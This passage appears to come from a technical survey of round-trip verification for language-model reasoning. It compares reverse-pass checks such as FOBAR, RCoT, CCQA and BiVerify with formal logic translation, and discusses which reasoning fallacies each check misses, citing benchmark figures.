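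Charles Sanders Peirce, the philosopher who introduced the idea of abduction, first described it as swapping the conclusion of a valid syllogism with its premise about the particular case. *Abductive Reasoning with Syllogistic Forms in Large Language Models* points out that abduction then has the form of affirming the consequent. So the valid step about Socrates passes only if the reverse pass makes a formally invalid inference, but a valid inference in the reverse pass is enough for the invalid step about rain to pass.

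The valid inference is also the easier of the two for the models. In *Abductive Reasoning with Syllogistic Forms in Large Language Models*, four models all scored 100% on deductions of the Socrates form without worked examples. They scored between 48% and 80% on abductions where the offered hypothesis was the right answer. The abduction set mixes three forms, only one of which reverses the Socrates step, and the models chose from a list instead of writing a premise. Still, the results suggest that a filter built on these models could accept a converse error more readily than the valid step it resembles.

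A model can even pass in both directions without using the rule. *Position* (2025) discusses base models, which are trained to continue text but not to follow instructions. Given "If Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner. Sam made dinner. Therefore," such a model would continue with "Ann had lunch". The paper argues that the model would do the same if the rule began "Either Ann had lunch, or", and that it is only producing a plausible continuation. A model that always supplies the missing clause would also turn "Ann had lunch" back into "Sam made dinner" in the reverse pass, so it would pass every round trip of this kind.

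### Abductive steps

Deductive Agreement, the check on abductive steps, tests the right direction. If the deductive model validly derives c from the proposed premise x' and the premise at hand, x' is sufficient. But a sufficient premise can still be useless. Suppose the rule is again that rain makes the street wet, and the conclusion to explain is "The street is wet".

Any conclusion follows from itself. Sprague and colleagues removed proposals that copied an input exactly, but a paraphrase of the conclusion, such as "The road is wet", would get past that filter and easily pass the check.

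"It rained" is also sufficient, even on a dry night when a pipe burst, and the check does not test whether it is true. A model may also keep the mistake after seeing later evidence. In one AbductionBench test, Salimi and colleagues gave models evidence about a cyberattack over four to six turns and asked after each turn who was responsible. The models rarely revised their first answer.

Finally, "It rained and the library is closed" is sufficient, because adding a premise never makes a valid deduction invalid. The deductive model might repeat the addition and produce "The street is wet and the library is closed." This entails the original conclusion and shares four words with it, so it could score as high as 0.76 on the 2022 measure.

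Better formal reasoning doesn't necessarily help. In classical logic, the fact that 2 + 2 is not 5 entails "if 2 + 2 equals 5, there is a blue car outside", because a conditional with a false first half counts as true. People generally reject this inference. Ozeki and colleagues found that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, accepted inferences of this form almost every time. Such a model could therefore approve "2 + 2 does not equal 5" as the missing premise for the conclusion about the blue car.

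### The problem of irrelevant conjunction

Philosophers of science have studied the library problem for decades. On a simple deductive account of confirmation, evidence E confirms a hypothesis H if H entails E. *Re-solving Irrelevant Conjunction with Probabilistic Independence* (Hawthorne and Fitelson, 2004) points out the unwelcome consequence that E also confirms "H and X" for any statement X, however irrelevant. *Irrelevant Conjunction and the Ratio Measure or Historical Skepticism* (Pitts, 2011) gives the example of observing white swans and becoming more confident that all swans are white and all lions are brave. Deductive Agreement uses the same rule, since it accepts a hypothesis when the observation follows from it.

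On Bayesian accounts, by contrast, evidence E confirms a hypothesis H if it makes H more probable, so that P(H | E) > P(H). *Bayesian Confirmation Philosophy and the Tacking Paradox (iv)* (2013) gives Fitelson's definition of an irrelevant addition: J is irrelevant to H with respect to evidence x if P(x | H) = P(x | J and H). In the paper's example, the evidence is astronomical data that supports general relativity's prediction of how much the sun bends light, and the irrelevant addition is the claim that the radioactivity of water from Fukushima is within acceptable levels.

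The problem survives the move to probabilities. When H entails E, Bayes' theorem gives

P(H | E) = P(H) / P(E)

and the same formula applies to "H and X". Suppose rain has a probability of 20%, a wet street has a probability of 25%, and rain always wets the street. Seeing a wet street then raises the probability of rain to 80%. If the library is closed half the time, whatever the weather, the probability that it rained and the library is closed rises from 10% to 40%. The evidence has confirmed the conjunction, although the probability that the library is closed is still 50%. Pitts likewise notes that the irrelevant part gets no confirmation of its own.

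One Bayesian response is that the evidence confirms the padded hypothesis less strongly. This is true if we measure confirmation by the increase in probability, which is 60 percentage points for rain and 30 for the conjunction, but not if we measure it by the ratio of the new probability to the old, which is four for both. Maher (2004), in *Bayesianism and Irrelevant Conjunction*, objects that such solutions do not hold for every measure of confirmation and only soften the conflict with intuition.

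The difference measure also gives an odd result when evidence counts against a hypothesis, a case Crupi and Tentori (2010) examine in *Irrelevant Conjunction*. If evidence lowers the probability of a hypothesis from 40% to 10%, it lowers the probability of that hypothesis combined with an independent claim of 50% probability from 20% to 5%. Adding the independent claim halves the measured drop from 30 points to 15.

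A round-trip check uses less information than either measure, because it ignores how probable a proposal was to begin with. One possible fix is to drop each part of a proposal in turn, rerun the deduction, and reject the proposal if any part wasn't needed. This would catch the library example. But it would also reject "A cold rain fell", where "cold" is unnecessary but harmless, and it wouldn't reject a false explanation whose parts are all needed.

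### The argument for the filter

None of these examples shows that the filter is useless, because its supporters can rely on a statistical argument:

1. If a step is valid, a good reverse model can usually recover its premises.
2. If a step is invalid, the model usually cannot.
3. The comparison measure can usually tell whether the premises came back.
4. Therefore, steps that pass are more likely to be valid than steps that fail.

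Information loss is a problem for the first premise, but its main effect is to waste valid steps. If the second premise holds, a filter that discards many valid steps still leaves a better collection than it started with. Converse errors and hasty generalizations are a problem for the second premise, which matters more to anyone who wants to trust the steps that pass.

The best reply is that a check can be useful without being logically sufficient, if the errors models actually make tend to break regeneration. A spelling checker misses "form" typed for "from", but it is useful because most typing errors do not produce real words. Likewise, when a model drops a premise, makes an arithmetic error or changes the subject, regeneration will usually fail to recover the original premises. On this view, affirming the consequent is one of the less common errors that the check misses.

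How good this reply is depends on how common such errors are. Let q be the share of invalid steps whose errors survive the round trip as easily as valid steps do. If valid steps pass with probability v and all other invalid steps pass with probability w, a valid step is

v / (qv + (1 − q)w)

times as likely to pass as an invalid one. With v at 80% and w at 10%, the ratio is 4.7 if q is 10%, but only 1.8 if q is 50%. Even if the filter caught every other error, so that w was zero, the ratio could not exceed 1/q. The 2022 ratings, designed for abductive steps, say little about q for deductive ones.

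### How often current models make these errors

Recent models seldom commit plain versions of these fallacies when asked whether a conclusion follows. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (Gu and Chen, 2026) included 50 groups of questions about fallacies with conditionals. Each group had a base question and four rewordings, and a model had to get all five right. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did so for 84% of the groups when answering directly and 98% when reasoning at length. Part of the gain could come from caution, because "cannot be determined" is the right answer to a typical question that invites the converse error. On 250 questions about "all" and "some", the reasoning version gave that answer 119 times, always wrongly. But it did not become less consistent in any other category, so caution is probably not the whole explanation. Ozeki and colleagues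 also found that reasoning models did very well on inferences that both formal logic and everyday judgment reject, such as inferring "it is raining and cold" from "it is raining".

Models do worse when an invalid argument has a believable conclusion. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022) reported that models, like people, judged syllogisms more accurately when the content supported the logic. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, measured this effect in newer open models. These are the shares of invalid syllogisms that two of the models correctly rejected:

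| Model | Believable conclusion, direct answer | Believable conclusion, step by step | Unbelievable conclusion, direct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 67.5% | 86.6% | 98.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 90.8% | 99.1% | 97.1% |

When it answered directly, the older model accepted about a third of the invalid arguments with believable conclusions, compared with 2% of those with unbelievable conclusions. Bertolazzi and colleagues also found that the models' internal representations of validity and plausibility are similar. When the researchers shifted a model's internal state towards "plausible", it became more likely to call an argument valid.

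A premise can be easy to regenerate even when the reasoning step is invalid. Take the premises "All dogs are canines" and "All labradors are canines", with the conclusion "All labradors are dogs". All three statements are true, but the step is invalid, because replacing labradors with wolves keeps both premises true and makes the conclusion false. If the check hides the second premise, the reverse pass can validly deduce it from the first premise and the conclusion.

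Step-by-step reasoning reduced the bias in both Qwen models, but *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models prompted to reason this way often showed the same bias as in their direct answers, with reasoning that looked logical but justified the wrong verdict. The problem was still prominent enough in 2026 to have its own shared research competition, which used 960 syllogisms and lowered a system's score if believability influenced its answers, according to *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026).

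Some models also misjudge arguments that use conditionals about duties. One item in *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) is an argument that denies the antecedent of the rule that anyone who wants to drive a car must have a license. GPT-4o and Microsoft's Phi-4 correctly called the argument invalid, but two Llama models called it valid, even with worked examples in the prompt.

Some apparent converse errors are reasonable readings of ordinary language. If someone says "If you mow the lawn, I'll give you $50", most people understand that you won't get the money unless you mow. On that reading, "if" means "if and only if", so inferring the mowing from the payment is valid and a round trip should accept it. *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models* (Morosi, Pantelidou et al., 2026) compared 25 models with 313 people in four languages. People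 adjusted their reading to the kind of conditional, while some models kept to the strict logical meaning and others applied a single reading to every conditional. A filter can therefore accept or reject a step because its models interpret "if" differently from the person who wrote it.

Hasty generalization seems to be more common than the converse error, at least in summaries. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) compared 4,900 model-written summaries with the original scientific texts. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B overgeneralized in 26% to 73% of cases, and newer models tended to do worse than older ones. A round trip might catch some of these errors, because if a summary turns a result about 40 elderly patients into a claim about everyone, the reverse pass cannot recover that detail unless another premise contains it, as the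 other premise did in the apple example.

Models also sometimes accept hasty generalizations from others. In *Truth or Sophistry?*, Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2026) chose questions that a model answered correctly and where it did not give in to a false claim stated without an argument. They then gave the model up to three fallacious arguments for the wrong answer. One argument was that silicon must be the most abundant element in the Earth's crust because sand is mostly silicon dioxide. On one set of questions, GPT-4 resisted hasty generalizations 79% of the time and DeepSeek-V3 96%. They tested the closed models in mid-2025, when GPT-4 was already old.

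Exam questions may also understate how often a model makes these errors while working on something else. The errors arise easily in diagnosis, where a model might reason that because a full disk makes a service slow, a slow service must have a full disk. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (Riddell, Riddell and colleagues, 2026) had six models diagnose faults in cloud software, and its list of 16 common reasoning failures includes both affirming the consequent and hasty generalization.

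Such errors can be hard to find in a long chain. In *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, Chi and Wang (2026) planted errors in chains of seven to ten steps and made the later steps consistent with them. Some of these errors applied a rule in the wrong direction. GPT-5 found the first unsupported step in 57.5% of the chains, and Gemini 3.1 found it in 82.5%. These figures cover several types of error, so they don't show how hard the reversed rules in particular were to find.

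None of these studies measures q, but *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (Richardson, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) provides a clue about how it might change. The study gave 38 models 383 problems designed to provoke fallacies that a theory of human reasoning predicts. In a typical problem, someone is either quiet and clever or tall and athletic, and is also quiet. The predicted fallacy is to conclude that the person is clever, even though a tall, athletic person can be quiet too. Models with higher ratings on a public leaderboard tended to have a larger share of wrong answers that matched the predicted fallacy. The correlation was moderate, at 0.36, and none of the models was newer than early 2025.

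The fallacy about the quiet person survives a round trip if the reverse pass makes the same kind of mistake and infers "quiet" from "clever". If other errors follow the same trend, q will rise as models improve, because the garbled and irrelevant conclusions that a round trip catches will disappear first. A simpler test is to reverse the order of the premises. On Richardson and colleagues' problems, this turned 68% of GPT-4.5's fallacies and half of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's into correct answers.

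## Checking an answer by recovering part of the question

A round trip can also test a whole solution. The check hides a number in the question, supplies the candidate answer, and has a model work out the hidden number. If the candidate is right, the model should recover the original number. This suits arithmetic word problems because one can often calculate an input from the result, as with the ages of Mia and Leo. It is also easy to check whether the two numbers match.

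### Hiding one number at a time

Suppose Jim watches television for 2 hours, then reads for half as long, and does this 3 times a week. How many hours does he spend on both in 4 weeks? The right answer is 36. If the check hides the 4 and supplies the answer, a model can work out that Jim spends 9 hours a week and that 36 / 9 = 4, which matches the hidden number. If a solution left out the reading and answered 24, the model would get 24 / 9, or about 2.7, which counts against that answer.

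Weng, Zhu and colleagues turned this idea into a method in *Large Language Models are Better Reasoners with Self-Verification* (2022). A model writes five solutions with some randomness, then rewrites the question and each candidate answer as a statement, such as "Jim spends 36 hours on television and reading in 4 weeks." It hides each number in the question in turn and tries ten times to recover it. The method selects the candidate with the most successful recoveries. Unlike the filter on single steps, it ranks the candidates, so it selects one even if all are wrong.

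With the check, the accuracy of OpenAI's code-davinci-002 on GSM8K rose from 60.8% to 65.1%. The lower figure came from one solution per question, while the check had five to choose from, so majority voting is a fairer comparison. When Weng and colleagues used the check to choose between the two most popular answers from a vote, accuracy rose only from 78.00% to 78.32%. On the other five arithmetic sets, the gains ranged from zero to 0.39 percentage points.

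On the 601 GSM8K questions where the five solutions included both right and wrong answers, the check chose a right one 58.9% of the time. A random choice would have been right 35.7% of the time, and the model's default answer, written with randomness turned off, was right 53.4% of the time. So the reverse pass gave some information about which answers were right, but not much more than the default answer did.

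### Adding forward and backward votes

Since a reverse pass can slip on a right answer or recover a number by luck from a wrong one, it makes sense to combine it with the forward vote. Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Forward-Backward Reasoning in Large Language Models for Mathematical Verification*, did this with a method called FOBAR. They also dropped the rewriting into statements, which can introduce its own mistakes. In one case the question put the number of students who like music at twice the number who prefer basketball, and the rewritten version had turned this into a claim about video games. FOBAR leaves the question as it is, replaces a number with x, and adds a fixed sentence that gives the candidate answer and asks for x. (Other researchers have used reversed questions like these as training data.)

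The forward score P_F(A) is the share of solutions that gave answer A, as in majority voting. The backward score is candidate A's share of all successful recoveries:

P_B(A) = (Z_A + ε) / (Z_total + kε)

Here Z_A is the number of times the reverse pass recovered a hidden number exactly when given answer A, Z_total is the sum of these counts over all k candidates, and ε is a tiny constant, 10^-8, that prevents division by zero. The combined score is

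P(A) ∝ P_F(A)^α × P_B(A)^(1−α)

Setting α to 1 gives majority voting, and setting it to 0 counts only the backward votes. Jiang and colleagues used 0.5, which makes the score a geometric mean, so an answer needs both forward and backward votes to score well.

In the paper's main example, the sum of three consecutive odd numbers is 69 and the task is to find the smallest. The answer is 21, since 21 + 23 + 25 = 69. Of 40 solutions, 16 gave 21 and 24 gave 23, so a majority vote picks the wrong answer. 23 is the middle number, the result of dividing 69 by 3 and stopping there.

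The check then replaces 69 with x. Given 21 as the smallest number, all ten reverse passes add up 21, 23 and 25 and get 69. Given 23, all ten add up 23, 25 and 27 and get 75. The backward score is almost 1 for 21, the right answer, and about 10^-9 for 23. The combined scores are √(0.4 × 1), or 0.63, for 21 and √(0.6 × 10^-9), or about 0.00002, for 23. An appendix to the paper gives a backward split of 0.8 to 0.2 for the same problem, and 21 still scores higher.

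The reverse pass helps here because adding three numbers is easier than finding them from their sum, and because the model has no reason to stop at the middle number when adding. If the model had misread 23 as the middle number in both passes, the reverse pass would have produced a sum of 69 and the check would have accepted the wrong answer.

Jiang and colleagues tested three OpenAI models on six sets of mathematical problems, with two styles of worked examples in the prompt. These are the average accuracies:

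| Model | Worked examples | Majority voting | Backward votes only | FOBAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | Standard | 81.4% | 82.1% | 83.5% |
| text-davinci-003 | Complex | 83.2% | 81.3% | 85.0% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Standard | 85.5% | 86.2% | 86.6% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Complex | 86.0% | 86.3% | 87.0% |
| GPT-4 | Standard | 91.1% | 91.2% | 91.4% |
| GPT-4 | Complex | 91.6% | 91.8% | 91.9% |

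The gain over majority voting shrinks from about two points with the weakest model to 0.3 points with GPT-4. Better models leave fewer errors to fix, but the gain also shrinks as a share of those errors, from about 11% to under 4%. Jiang and colleagues ran each experiment once, so the 0.3-point gain could be noise. In the same tests, Weng and colleagues' method did worse than majority voting in all six rows, though the developers of a competing method reported this result.

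Such a ranking can only choose an answer that at least one forward solution reached. With GPT-3.5-Turbo and complex examples, majority voting got 505 questions wrong, and in 211 of these no solution had reached the right answer. FOBAR fixed a net 54 of the other 294. One reason it didn't fix more is that the reverse pass recovered hidden numbers only about twice as often from right answers as from wrong ones.

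The check also requires a lot of compute. A GSM8K question contains 3.8 numbers on average, and FOBAR runs eight reverse passes for each number and candidate. Two candidates therefore require about 61 reverse passes, on top of the 10 forward solutions that GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 wrote. Using the same compute for more forward solutions would probably not have achieved the same gain, because majority voting had already levelled off.

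### Numbers that cannot come back

Some questions contain numbers that the answer doesn't depend on. In an example from Weng and colleagues, Dana works 9 hours on Friday, 10 on Saturday and 3 on Sunday at $13 an hour, and the question is how much she earns at the weekend. The answer is $169 however long she works on Friday, so a reverse pass could only guess the 9. Weng and colleagues therefore hide every number in turn instead of picking one at random.

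Jiang and colleagues argue that superfluous numbers do little harm to FOBAR, because they are equally hard to recover from every candidate answer and so don't affect the order of the candidates. This is true for ranking, but a filter that accepts an answer only if every hidden number is recovered would falsely reject the right answer about Dana.

Numbers that affect the answer can also be impossible to recover. Suppose someone packs 38 eggs into boxes of 6 and wants to know how many are left over. The answer is 2. If the check hides the 38, the total could be 8, 14, 20 or any other number that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 6. If it hides the 6, the boxes could hold 3, 4, 6, 9, 12, 18 or 36 eggs. Ranking doesn't solve this, because the right answer gets no reliable votes and may lose to a wrong one. Questions that ask for a rounded figure, the largest item in a list, or a yes or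 no have the same problem, since many inputs lead to the same answer.

Sometimes two different answers recover the same number from the question. Joan finds 15 dimes in her jacket and 4 in her shorts, and the question is how much money she has. The expected answer was 1.9, in dollars, but some solutions gave 190, the amount in cents. Working backward from either answer gives 4 dimes in the shorts. The backward vote favoured 190 by 57% to 43%, and FOBAR chose 1.9 only because the forward vote favoured it by 70% to 30%.

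### Rebuilding the whole question

Another approach is to hide the entire question and have a model reconstruct it from the written solution. *RCoT* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2023) includes a problem in which Mary receives 18 new potted plants. She already has 2 on each of her 40 window ledges, and will give away 1 from each ledge. The model calculated that 80 − 40 = 40 plants remain, leaving out the 18 new ones. When it reconstructed the question from this solution, the new plants were missing, which exposed the mistake.

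RCoT breaks the original problem and the reconstruction into lists of conditions. For each condition on one list, the model decides whether it follows from the other list. A condition that appears only in the original suggests that the model overlooked it in the solution, and one that appears only in the reconstruction suggests that the model made it up. RCoT also compares the questions in the two versions. It then gives the model a list of the differences and has it revise the solution.

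On GSM8K, the check helped only when the comparison was detailed. ChatGPT scored 79.0% without the check, 82.0% with the detailed comparison, and 74.2% when Xue and colleagues had it compare the two questions as a whole. Across seven sets of problems, one run of RCoT averaged 79.4%, against 83.5% for majority voting over 30 solutions, but used about a third of the tokens. Combining three runs of RCoT raised the average to 84.5% and used about as many tokens as voting.

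Xue and colleagues also sorted 100 of ChatGPT's wrong answers by type of error and recorded whether RCoT found the cause:

| Error | Found | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooked a condition | 5 | 6 |
| Made up or changed a condition | 16 | 31 |
| Misread what the question wanted | 5 | 8 |
| Calculation, logic and other errors | 0 | 55 |

RCoT explained 26 of the 45 errors in reading the question and none of the 55 others, because its reverse pass works from the solution. Suppose a solution to the problem about Jim correctly finds 9 hours a week but then miscalculates 9 × 4 as 32. The solution still mentions all the original numbers, so a model can rebuild the question perfectly. FOBAR would probably catch this mistake, because its reverse pass uses only the answer, and 32 / 9 is not 4.

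A reconstruction can also cause false alarms. In another of the paper's problems, Rebecca has 99 bananas, 9 eggs and 27 marbles, and wants to split the eggs into groups of 3. A correct solution doesn't need to mention the bananas, but if the reconstruction leaves them out, RCoT will treat them as an overlooked condition.

*CCQA* (Kim and Yoon, 2025) applied the idea to very small models, with 135 million to 3 billion parameters. These models were bad at reconstructing questions, so a version of Google's Flan-T5 fine-tuned for the task did it instead. Each small model wrote five solutions. If at least three gave the same answer, CCQA kept that answer. Otherwise, Flan-T5 wrote a question for each solution, and CCQA chose the solution whose question was most similar to the original. The similarity score weighted overlapping words and phrases at 0.4 and the similarity of the sentences' embeddings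 at 0.6.

On GSM8K, this method beat majority voting by an average of 1.4 points across eight models. Where the vote had no majority, accuracy rose from 19.2% to 22.1%. The largest improvement in such cases was on StrategyQA, where accuracy rose from 36.9% to 48.0%, which is still no better than random guessing on yes-or-no questions.

The similarity score is likely to miss calculation errors for the same reason that RCoT does. In one of Kim and Yoon's examples, a solution subtracts 11 pounds of strawberries from 30 and gets 19. Flan-T5 turned the solution into a question that gives the 11 and the 30 and asks for the rest. If the solution had gotten 18, the ideal reconstructed question would be the same.

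### Testing the answer against the conditions

The answer to the egg problem, 2, can be checked without recovering the 38, by confirming that 38 − 2 = 36 and that 36 divides evenly by 6. The same check rejects 3, since 35 does not divide evenly by 6. *BiVerify* (Zou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of backward check. A model plans how to test the candidate answer against the conditions in the problem, for example by substituting it into an equation or checking that it lies in the allowed range. The model can use software for exact calculation. The check works from the answer back to the question, but it is not strictly a round trip because nothing has to be regenerated.

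BiVerify combines this check with a forward check, which splits the solution into a series of claims. Each claim must follow from the problem and the claims already verified, and the answer must cover everything the problem requires. If either check fails, the model revises the solution or improves the plan for checking it. Any change to the solution cancels its earlier passes, so the system accepts a solution only when the same version has passed both checks. The system runs at most four checks and then returns the latest version, even if it hasn't accepted that version.

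Zou and colleagues tested seven model settings on 170 competition problems:

| Setting | Start | Backward only | Forward only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 44.1% | 61.2% | 60.6% | 71.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, reasoning on | 88.8% | 89.4% | 86.5% | 88.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 38.8% | 57.1% | 69.4% | 75.9% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 22.9% | 29.4% | 70.6% | 70.6% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, reasoning on | 50.6% | 61.2% | 63.5% | 66.5% |
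| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 36.5% | 40.0% | 40.0% | 41.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, reasoning on | 37.6% | 42.4% | 39.4% | 45.9% |
| Mean | 45.6% | 54.4% | 61.4% | 65.7% |

Most of the large apparent advantage of forward checks over backward ones comes from GPT-5.4 mini with reasoning off. Without that row, the means are 59.9% for forward checks and 58.6% for backward ones. Combining the two helped more consistently. Over all 1,190 attempts, the combination corrected 261 of the 647 answers that were initially wrong and made 22 of the 543 right ones wrong. Forward checks alone corrected 210 and also made 22 wrong, while backward checks alone corrected 119 and made 15 wrong.

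The full system brought no net gain in the strongest setting, DeepSeek-V4-Flash with reasoning on. The model started at 88.8%, and the system solved one more problem from the hardest set but failed on one that the model had already solved. With reasoning off, the system raised the same model from 44.1% to 71.2%, still well below what turning reasoning on achieved by itself. Some of the benefit in the weaker settings may therefore come from giving the model more opportunity to think, regardless of the check's direction. The system used about 28 model calls and half a million tokens per problem with reasoning off.

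Zou and colleagues also counted the corrections made by each direction of checking in the combined system. Backward checks produced a net gain of 199 right answers and forward checks 40. These numbers are not comparable, because the backward check always runs first and can correct any mistake before the forward check runs. When each direction ran alone, forward checks produced the larger net gain, 188 compared with 104 for backward checks.

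### Right answers that prove little

A backward check can pass an incomplete answer. Suppose a problem asks for all numbers whose square is 9, and the model answers only "3". That answer satisfies the equation, and if the 9 is hidden, squaring 3 recovers it. Neither check reveals that −3 is missing. Zou and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and leave completeness to the forward check.

A right answer reached by invalid steps also passes the check. *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of simplifying 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes, which happens to give the correct 1/4. If the check hides the 16, the reverse pass solves x/64 = 1/4 and recovers 16. The reverse pass isn't given the solution steps, so it can't detect the invalid crossing out. Weng and colleagues accept that this makes their method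 unsuitable for evaluating the reasoning itself.

Mang and colleagues examined correct answers from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model that had been rewarded only for its final answers. They sorted the flaws they found into six types:

| Flaw | Cases |
|---|---|
| Using an operation without checking that it is allowed, such as dividing by x when x might be 0 | 34 |
| An unsound method that works by numerical coincidence | 22 |
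| Testing a few cases and declaring a general rule | 21 |
| A "miracle step", where the right result appears without a derivation | 21 |
| An unproved assumption that happens to hold | 18 |
| An error that doesn't affect the answer | 15 |

The miracle steps may come from memory. When Mang and colleagues made the model answer without any reasoning, the right answer was among its 64 most likely answers for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% of those with other flaws. A model that remembers a problem might also remember the number that a check hides, in which case recovering it would be weak evidence that the reasoning is sound.

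The share of correct answers that rest on bad reasoning varies by model and task. Kawabata and Sugawara (2024), in *Rationale-Aware Answer Verification by Pairwise Self-Evaluation*, found that Llama-2 7B got 59% of its answers on StrategyQA right, but GPT-4 judged the reasoning valid for only 19% of those. Yes-or-no questions make lucky guesses easy, so this is close to a worst case. Kawabata and Sugawara also trained a model to pick out good solutions, based only on whether the final answer was correct. Given five solutions, only one of which had valid reasoning, it chose that one 30% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

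In newer results, small models still often reach correct answers through flawed reasoning. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) covers 10,734 solutions and reports flawed reasoning behind 50% of the correct answers from Mistral-7B, 55% from Llama-3-8B and 69% from Qwen-2.5-7B. Even on GSM8K, where guessing is hard, the shares ranged from 44% to 63%. A solution counted as flawed if it scored below 0.8 on a measure of reasoning quality, so these percentages depend on that threshold.

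Stronger models more often reach correct answers through sound reasoning. Mang and colleagues collected 32 questions that their small Qwen model had answered correctly at least once in 32 attempts, but never with sound reasoning. On these, 4 of GPT-5's 29 correct answers had flawed reasoning, as did 8 of 27 from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11 of 26 from Claude Sonnet 4 and 12 of 25 from o4-mini. The rates on ordinary problems are probably lower, because these questions were chosen for being easy to answer correctly with flawed reasoning.

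*ReasoningFlow* (2026) traces how the steps of reasoning models depend on one another, and finds that 79.6% of erroneous steps have no connection to the final answer, often because the model abandoned that line of thought. A check on the answer alone reasonably ignores these. Another 14.4% lead to a wrong answer, which a reverse pass may catch. The remaining 6.0% feed into a correct answer. This means that about three in ten of the erroneous steps that an answer depends on still lead to a correct one, and even a perfect check on the answer would accept those solutions.

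## Translating a step into formal logic and back

A system can catch the invalid steps behind correct answers only by checking the steps themselves. Software can do this with certainty once the premises and the conclusion are in a formal language. A logic solver tests whether premises entail a conclusion by adding the negation of the conclusion to the premises and searching for a situation in which all of these statements are true. If there is none, the premises entail the conclusion. For the inference from "If it rained, the street is wet" and "The street is wet" to "It rained", the solver finds a situation in which the street is wet but it did not rain. It therefore rejects this converse error, which a round trip between sentences can accept.

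*VeriCoT* (2025) applies this to chains of thought. It translates each step into first-order logic, a formal language with symbols for "all", "some", "not" and "if", and uses the solver Z3 to test whether the step follows from the formulas already established. *Prove What You Can* (2026) passes each step and its stated premises to a theorem prover. It leaves out any step whose translation or proof fails, but doesn't count the failure as evidence of an error.

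The guarantee covers only the formulas. In first-order logic, the rule "Every bus on route 7 stops at the museum" becomes

∀x (Route7(x) → Museum(x))

which reads "for every x, if x is a bus on route 7, then x stops at the museum". Suppose a model reverses the implication and writes ∀x (Museum(x) → Route7(x)). Given that this bus stops at the museum, the solver will now prove that it is on route 7. The deduction from the formulas is flawless, but the English step is the converse error again, this time with a proof attached. Using a solver moves the risk from the deduction to the translation.

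*Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References* (Ansari and Liza, 2026) gives an idea of how large this risk is. OpenAI's o3-mini translated the steps of human-written proofs, and Z3 tested whether each step followed from the premises its writer had cited. Ansari and Liza examined 50 of the steps that passed and found four unfaithful translations. Another 39 steps did not follow even from the full set of premises. The cause was bad human reasoning in 21 of these, mistranslation in 11, and mistakes in the dataset in 7. The original premises already came with formulas, so o3-mini had to translate only the intermediate conclusions. A model that has to translate everything has more chances to go wrong. Ansari and Liza also had to check that the premises were consistent, because any step would pass if they contradicted each other.

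### Two places to compare

A round trip can check a translation by having a model that hasn't seen the original sentence turn the formula back into English. One can then compare the two English sentences, or translate the new sentence into a second formula and compare the two formulas.

Comparing formulas looks more rigorous, because a solver can decide whether they are equivalent. It searches for a situation in which one formula is true and the other false, and if there is none, they mean the same thing. This needs no threshold, and a difference in wording does no harm as long as both formulas use the same vocabulary. (To a solver, "StopsAt" and "HaltsAt" are unrelated symbols.) But consider what happens to the reversed rule about buses:

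- Original sentence: Every bus on route 7 stops at the museum.
- First formula: ∀x (Museum(x) → Route7(x))
- Back-translation: Every bus that stops at the museum is on route 7.
- Second formula: ∀x (Museum(x) → Route7(x))

The two formulas are identical, so the check accepts the first one even though it is wrong. The only mistake was in the first translation. The second translation accurately described the wrong formula, and the third turned that description back into the same formula. The check never compares either formula with the original sentence, so a wrong formula passes whenever the two later translations are faithful.

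Comparing the English sentences can expose the error because they mean different things, but only if the comparison measure reflects that difference. These two sentences share nine words, and the back-translation adds only "that" and "is", so their cosine similarity, based on plain word counts, is about 0.90. In *VeriTrans*, Liu, Srivastva and colleagues (2026) use a similar measure that gives rarer words more weight, and accept a translation if it scores 0.75 or above. They state that this does not test whether the sentence and the formula are equivalent. On 2,100 specifications, the filter kept about 68% of the translations. About 94% of these led a solver to the right verdict, compared with 94.46% of all translations, so the filter discarded about a third of them without visibly improving accuracy.

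Suppose the back-translator receives the reversed formula but corrects the mistake by writing the more sensible "Every bus on route 7 stops at the museum". The English sentences now match, so comparing them leads to a false acceptance, as Brislin warned for human translators. Translating the new sentence into logic would give the correct formula, which differs from the first, so comparing the formulas would expose the error. More generally, comparing formulas can reject a wrong formula only if one of the later translations also goes wrong.

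The comparison still has some value, because a sentence vague or complicated enough to cause one mistranslation may well cause a different one on the next attempt. Disagreement between the formulas is therefore a sign of a difficult sentence. But an error will pass if the later translations describe and reproduce it faithfully.

Some related checks avoid this problem. *QMFOL* (2026) starts from a formula that is correct by construction, has a model write it in English, translates the English back into logic, and uses a theorem prover to compare the two formulas. The check therefore tests the English against a correct reference. *SymDiag* (2026) translates a reasoning step into logic twice, once directly and once from a stricter English restatement, and compares the two results without back-translation. Both translations start from the original step, so a reversed implication in only one of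 them would show up.

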